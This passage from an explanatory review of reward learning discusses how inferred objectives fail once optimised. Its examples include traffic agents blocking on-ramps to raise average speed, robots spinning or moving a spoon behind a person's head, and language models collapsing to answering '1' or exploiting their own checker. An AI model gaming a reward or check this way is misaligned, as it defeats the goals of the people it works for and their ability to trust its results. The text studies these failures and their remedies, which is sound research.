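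Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the rewards it produces. Their theorems rule out a guarantee of success but don't show how often a method will fail. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors and a more accurate one reduced them.

Recent work tries to make the models more accurate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers the preferences of language models together with their limited planning, impatience and tendency to repeat earlier actions, because a simpler method might mistake these flaws for preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback, so that a judgment likely to reflect a bias counts for less. *Learning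 the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most methods also assume people's behaviour doesn't change over time. Such methods could misread someone who is still finding out what works.

For each of these improvements, the designer must decide which flaws to look for. If the true flaw isn't among them, the method will still produce an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the model of behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

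### Evidence that separates the explanations

New evidence is most useful when it comes from situations where the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that observing someone in two environments can identify their reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. Alice's free afternoon helps in a similar way because it changes what she can do. But the proof relies on a correct model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity can remain after observing any number of environments, because a planner that ignores the goal can fit the behaviour in all of them.

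Known constraints also help. If Alice's calendar shows she had no free time all month, the robot can disregard that month's photographs instead of treating them as evidence that she likes mess. In some cases the goal is known, which makes it easier to infer what a person believes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis server who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing.

The robot can also create the variation it needs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a learner whose actions put another player in different environments, so the player's responses reveal more about its reward. The robot could do Alice's shopping to give her a free afternoon. If it suspects she hates the mess but puts off tidying, it could tidy one shelf and see whether she deliberately messes it up again.

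An intervention can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are also consistent with the adverts having overridden what people wanted. The system has to assume which influences count as manipulation, because it can't learn this from the purchases.

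Asking Alice is often easier. If her answer is right nine times in ten, whichever explanation is true, it moves the odds to 9 to 1, as much as seeing the study still messy after two free afternoons. A question can also cover things her behaviour would never reveal, such as whether she cares about the far-away vase or wants breathable air. But her answer is still a kind of behaviour, and the robot has to assume she understands the question and usually tells the truth.

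Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces ambiguity if each can detect some change that the other can't. They add that in a single, unchanging environment, most of the sources they studied miss similar changes, so collecting several kinds of data there may achieve little.

### Rooms that several people share

Most homes contain the results of several people's choices. Suppose Alice and Ben share a flat and set the thermostat halfway between the temperatures they prefer. It always reads 20°C. A robot that assumes one occupant will infer a person who wants 20°C, and there may be no such person:

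| Alice prefers | Ben prefers | Both at home | Alice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C |
| 18°C | 22°C | 20°C | 18°C |
| 22°C | 18°C | 20°C | 22°C |

A year of readings with both at home can't distinguish these rows, but one weekend with Ben away can. Even then, we have to assume that the two have equal influence when they are together. If Ben usually gets his way, he might want something close to 20°C whatever Alice wants.

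People also act for each other's sake. Alice may keep the kitchen clean only because Ben likes it clean, and let it get dirty while he is away. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that each person's own reward remains ambiguous even if the observer knows exactly how much each person cares about the others. Seeing each person in two groups can reduce this ambiguity, and under certain conditions it identifies everyone's reward up to a constant. One condition is that the groups differ enough in how each person's actions affect what happens, so seeing Alice in two flats with equally tidy flatmates might not be enough.

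Even if the robot learns that Alice wants 18°C and Ben wants 22°C, it still has to choose a temperature when both are at home. It can't tell from the usual thermostat reading of 20°C whether both consider that a fair compromise or one of them has given up arguing.

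## Why do inferred objectives fail once they are optimised, and what limits the damage?

An agent that only copies people can do well with an ambiguous or slightly wrong objective, because it stays in situations where the objective fits. Errors matter more once the agent searches for behaviour that scores higher than anything people do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. A few self-driving cars were meant to shorten everyone's journeys, but they were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. With human drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The trained cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps to the motorway, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

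People hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so records of normal traffic contain almost no evidence that average speed is the wrong objective. A longer record of the same drivers would only make average speed look like a safer choice.

### A proxy that works where people go

A *proxy* is a reward function that stands in for the intended objective. Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy against a *base policy*, which is some normal way of behaving, such as human driving. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The correlation between them is

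r = E[ (R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ(R̃) · (R − mean of R)/σ(R) ]

and R̃ counts as an *r-correlated proxy* if r is greater than zero. The averages and standard deviations (σ) cover the states and actions that the base policy produces, weighted by how often it produces them. A proxy can therefore be wildly wrong in a state that people never enter without any effect on r.

In this scheme, *reward hacking* means that an agent optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An agent that improves on the base policy, but by less than it could have, isn't hacking.

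The main theorem limits how much harm the proxy can do:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

Both gains compare the new policy with the base policy, in standard deviations. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's distribution over states and actions departs from the base policy's:

χ² = E[ new share / base share − 1 ]

This average is taken over whatever the new policy visits. Suppose the base policy splits its time equally between two rooms and the new policy spends all its time in one. The new policy's share of time in that room is twice the base policy's, so χ² is 1. If it spends all its time in a room that the base policy used 1% of the time, χ² is 99. If the base policy never used the room, the theorem gives no guarantee.

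Now suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the theorem allows it to fall by 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise

proxy reward − λ·√χ², with λ = σ(R̃)·√(1 − r²)

A more accurate proxy needs a smaller penalty, and a perfect one needs none. χ² can't be calculated exactly in a large environment, so it is estimated with a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart.

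They tested this in the traffic simulator and four other environments. One agent set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, with a proxy that left out the political cost. Another gave insulin to simulated patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A third watered tomatoes in a gridworld, where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. The fourth was a language model trained on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength in each case. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

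| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (the same) | (not run) |

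Optimising the proxy alone led to hacking in every environment. The penalty on states and actions prevented hacking in all four environments where it differs from a penalty on actions. The insulin results show why penalising states matters. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost normally at any one moment, but the patient's blood sugar gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

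Developers of language models usually measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows much more slowly than χ² when an agent does something rare. χ² rises from 1 to 99 between the two examples with rooms, while KL rises only from 0.7 to 4.6. But the χ² penalty did only slightly better than the KL penalty in the language-model test (16.94 against 16.81).

The penalty can also limit improvement. With it, the agent achieved more than 80% of the possible gain over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tests, but only 11% in the pandemic test.

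### Six ways to fit the evidence and miss the goal

Several methods from earlier sections also had objectives that fitted what people did but led an agent somewhere else:

| Failure | Instance | Does better search make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a nuisance variable | Learnfun could give a timer as much weight as real progress | Only if the agent can affect the variable |
| Freezing or pausing | Playfun paused Tetris for good just before it lost | Usually, because it finds the pause more reliably, though it may also find a way to avoid the losing position |
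| Preserving the status quo | RLSP would give a robot no reason to tidy a room that Alice left messy | Not much, because doing nothing is easy to find |
| Missing what was never at risk | With RLSP, a robot broke a vase that Alice's routes never went near | Yes, it finds more shortcuts that damage things with no weight |
| Crediting people with what they did not cause | A system that read people's emails treated a phishing message as a sign of the recipient's interests | Yes, the agent pursues the false interest more effectively |
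| Shifting costs to others | An assistant froze a bystander so that its user could reach a goal sooner | Yes, it finds more gains at other people's expense |

A weak search can hide most of these errors, so an agent may pass early tests and fail once it becomes more capable.

### Accurate rewards that produce useless robots

Inferred objectives can still fail when they are learned from deliberate feedback. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural networks to predict which of two robot attempts was better. The simulated robots had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm. Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the network's reward and another on the true reward.

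| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the network's reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the network scored the unsuccessful robot higher than the successful one, so the search had worked and the reward was at fault.

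In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Fast-moving arms had earned slightly more reward on average in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. No arm in the data had spun like this, and at that speed even a small weight produced a large score. In the feeding task, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly all the recordings. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance, which becomes negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth. Moving the spoon behind the person's head therefore scored higher than feeding them.

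Tien and colleagues use the term *causal confusion* for this problem, in which a model relies on something that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Hiding irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help with feeding, where the spoon's position matters but the network had learned the wrong rule for it.

Leaving out a relevant measurement was just as harmful. In a separate feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the network had no information about where the food was. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. In the scratching task, enlarging the network, adding comparisons and removing irrelevant measurements all failed to produce a useful robot. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a signal that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

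Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor guide to how well the robots would behave. Some networks trained on the choices of simulated people who made errors were at least as accurate as those trained on perfect choices, but they led to far worse robot behaviour. Larger networks could also match the true reward more closely than smaller ones on the training data, but less closely on the states that robots reached later.

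A correct reward doesn't always prevent this kind of confusion either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents rewarded for getting the coin could learn to run right instead.

### Language models that reward their own agreement

Researchers have also trained language models on a regularity in the models' own answers. The usual way to train a model on maths problems is to reward correct answers, which requires someone to know them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, instead rewarded answers that the model gave often:

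1. The model answers the same problem 32 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Each attempt earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The model updates on these rewards and moves to new problems, where its new answers set the labels.

This works at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's scores on three sets of competition problems roughly doubled at their peak. On two of the three training collections, the method performed as well as training with the correct answers.

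On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, with 17,398 problems, scores peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with a few random words and the answer 1, which earned full reward because all 32 attempts agreed. Longer training on one of the easier collections also led to a collapse.

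He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain part of this mathematically. If the majority answer has probability p, a complete update changes it to

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its previous version. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction, and the formula is the same for right and wrong answers. The proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. It therefore explains why the model becomes more confident, but not why it switches to the same answer for every problem.

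He et al. also trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

They then compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Performance rose and later fell with all of them, in ways that depended on the formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in an answer favours short answers, so the model became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to fail, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under long training in every model tested except one specialised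 in maths, which stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when its reward was its own confidence.

Several changes delayed the collapse or avoided it during the experiments. Shafayat and colleagues took all the labels from the original model instead of updating them, which made training much more stable with similar results. They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and performance kept improving through three passes over the data, reaching about the level of training with correct answers on the full collection. They could pick out the easy problems using only how often the model's answers agreed. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) similarly filters out unsuitable questions by difficulty and by how close the vote is between the top two answers.

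Small training sets also prevented collapse in He and colleagues' tests. Over 600 steps, models trained on 128 or fewer problems didn't collapse, while those trained on 512 or more always did. One model trained on 32 problems improved on other problems even though almost all its majority answers were wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests that wrong votes often do little harm because training adds up the effects of many problems, and the errors partly cancel out. Models trained on correct answers still performed better in the end.

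Agreement may also contain more information than a reward of 0 or 1 can use. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) uses the solutions that agree to guide the model word by word. This raised the accuracy of single answers by up to 12 percentage points and beat reinforcement learning without labels by 6 points, with a seventh of the computing. The trained model also solved some problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, so the method did more than make it surer of answers it already favoured.

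### What the remedies cost

Penalising departures from observed behaviour has the strongest theoretical support, but the designer must choose the penalty's size, λ. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best size by checking the true reward, but a designer who has to infer the goal can't do this. Sometimes no size works. Suppose a safe agent scores 10 on the proxy, a truly better one scores 14 and a hacking one scores 30. The penalty is λ times an agent's departure from the safe one, which is 4 for the better agent and 6 for the hacking agent. After the penalty, the better agent outscores the safe one only if λ is below 1, and outscores the hacking one only if λ is above 8.

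In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a suitable λ in four gridworlds, with two kinds of penalty and two ways of choosing actions. In nine of the 16 combinations, they found no suitable value in any of ten runs. The penalty is probably most useful where good behaviour is already close to what people do.

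The agent can also exploit the measure of departure. When Tien and colleagues added a KL penalty, the robots did even worse. The classifier used to estimate departure was fixed before training, so the robots could find states that it misjudged. Laidlaw and colleagues keep updating their classifier as the agent changes.

Opryshko and colleagues propose screening the agent's experiences instead. When a reward is surprising, their program predicts how the agent would behave with and without learning from that experience. It discards the experience if learning from it would lead to behaviour that the agent's current reward model scores lower. This did about as well as training on the true reward in seven tasks, though it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the simulated robots. But the method needs initial data free of hacking, and it can't help if the reward model has already learned the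 wrong goal. For example, if the model had learned to reward a robot's speed, the program would keep experiences that teach the robot to spin.

**Uncertainty over rewards** makes the agent prepare for many possible goals. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train it to do well under the worst reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. The true gain is then at least

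r·(proxy gain) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With the earlier figures (r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1), this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8 when χ² is 1, but makes almost no difference when χ² is 4. In experiments, the method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, but was only competitive under the true reward.

The designer still has to choose r, and there is no established way to do so. Planning for every possible goal can also make an agent too cautious. Considering only goals that are weighted sums of known features reduces this problem, but it helps less if the real goal depends on other features. Combining the scores of several reward models is simpler, but it brought only a limited improvement in the language-model test.

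Early stopping can limit the damage with few labelled problems. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems with correct answers, and stopped training when performance on them peaked. Performance on the other test sets was also near its peak at that point. Early stopping preserves the early gains but leaves the objective unchanged, so the agent can't improve further. A designer can also use a weak score for decisions that put less optimisation pressure on it, such as selecting or filtering finished attempts. Liang and colleagues found that the best robot evaluators rank attempts well enough for this, although their moment-by-moment scores are much less reliable as rewards.

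Failure examples take more work to collect, but for robots the work can be small, as with the flawed attempts that took annotators about a minute to mark. Unlike early stopping, they correct the objective itself. However, Liang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can reject only the kinds of failure that its examples include, unless it has some other way to connect the scene with the instruction. An agent that keeps searching may find a kind of failure that the examples don't include.

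**Asking the person** about the agent's latest behaviour provides feedback on the new states it reaches, but this may not be enough to fix the problem. Tien and colleagues collected ten new attempts from the robot, added comparisons that included them, and continued training both the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds of this, the network still predicted the comparisons well and the robot still performed poorly. More specific questions might work better. A person who sees the arm spinning could say that speed doesn't matter, so the network wouldn't have to infer this from more comparisons. However, each question takes the person's time, and the robot can't ask about a side effect that neither of them has noticed.

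**Using the weak signal only as a supplement** to a stated goal keeps its errors from redefining success, as with the progress scores that only shape a robot's reward. *JURY-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The model's votes select a candidate answer, which earns the reward only if it passes a proof check. If the check fails, the method does not fall back on rewarding the majority answer, because that would let errors in the votes redefine success.

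The check has to be more reliable than the votes. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a model for writing text to which a second model assigns high probability. The first model can't raise this reward just by agreeing with itself, but it might still learn to write plausible mistakes. He et al. had a model check its own solutions to puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Around step 200, the model exploited its own checker and the rewards became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered, and the model's real performance kept improving.

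This remedy works only if someone states the goal in a form that a program can check. That is easy for arithmetic and formal proofs. A robot in Alice's home can check whether it has reached the purple door, but not whether she will be happy with everything it did on the way.
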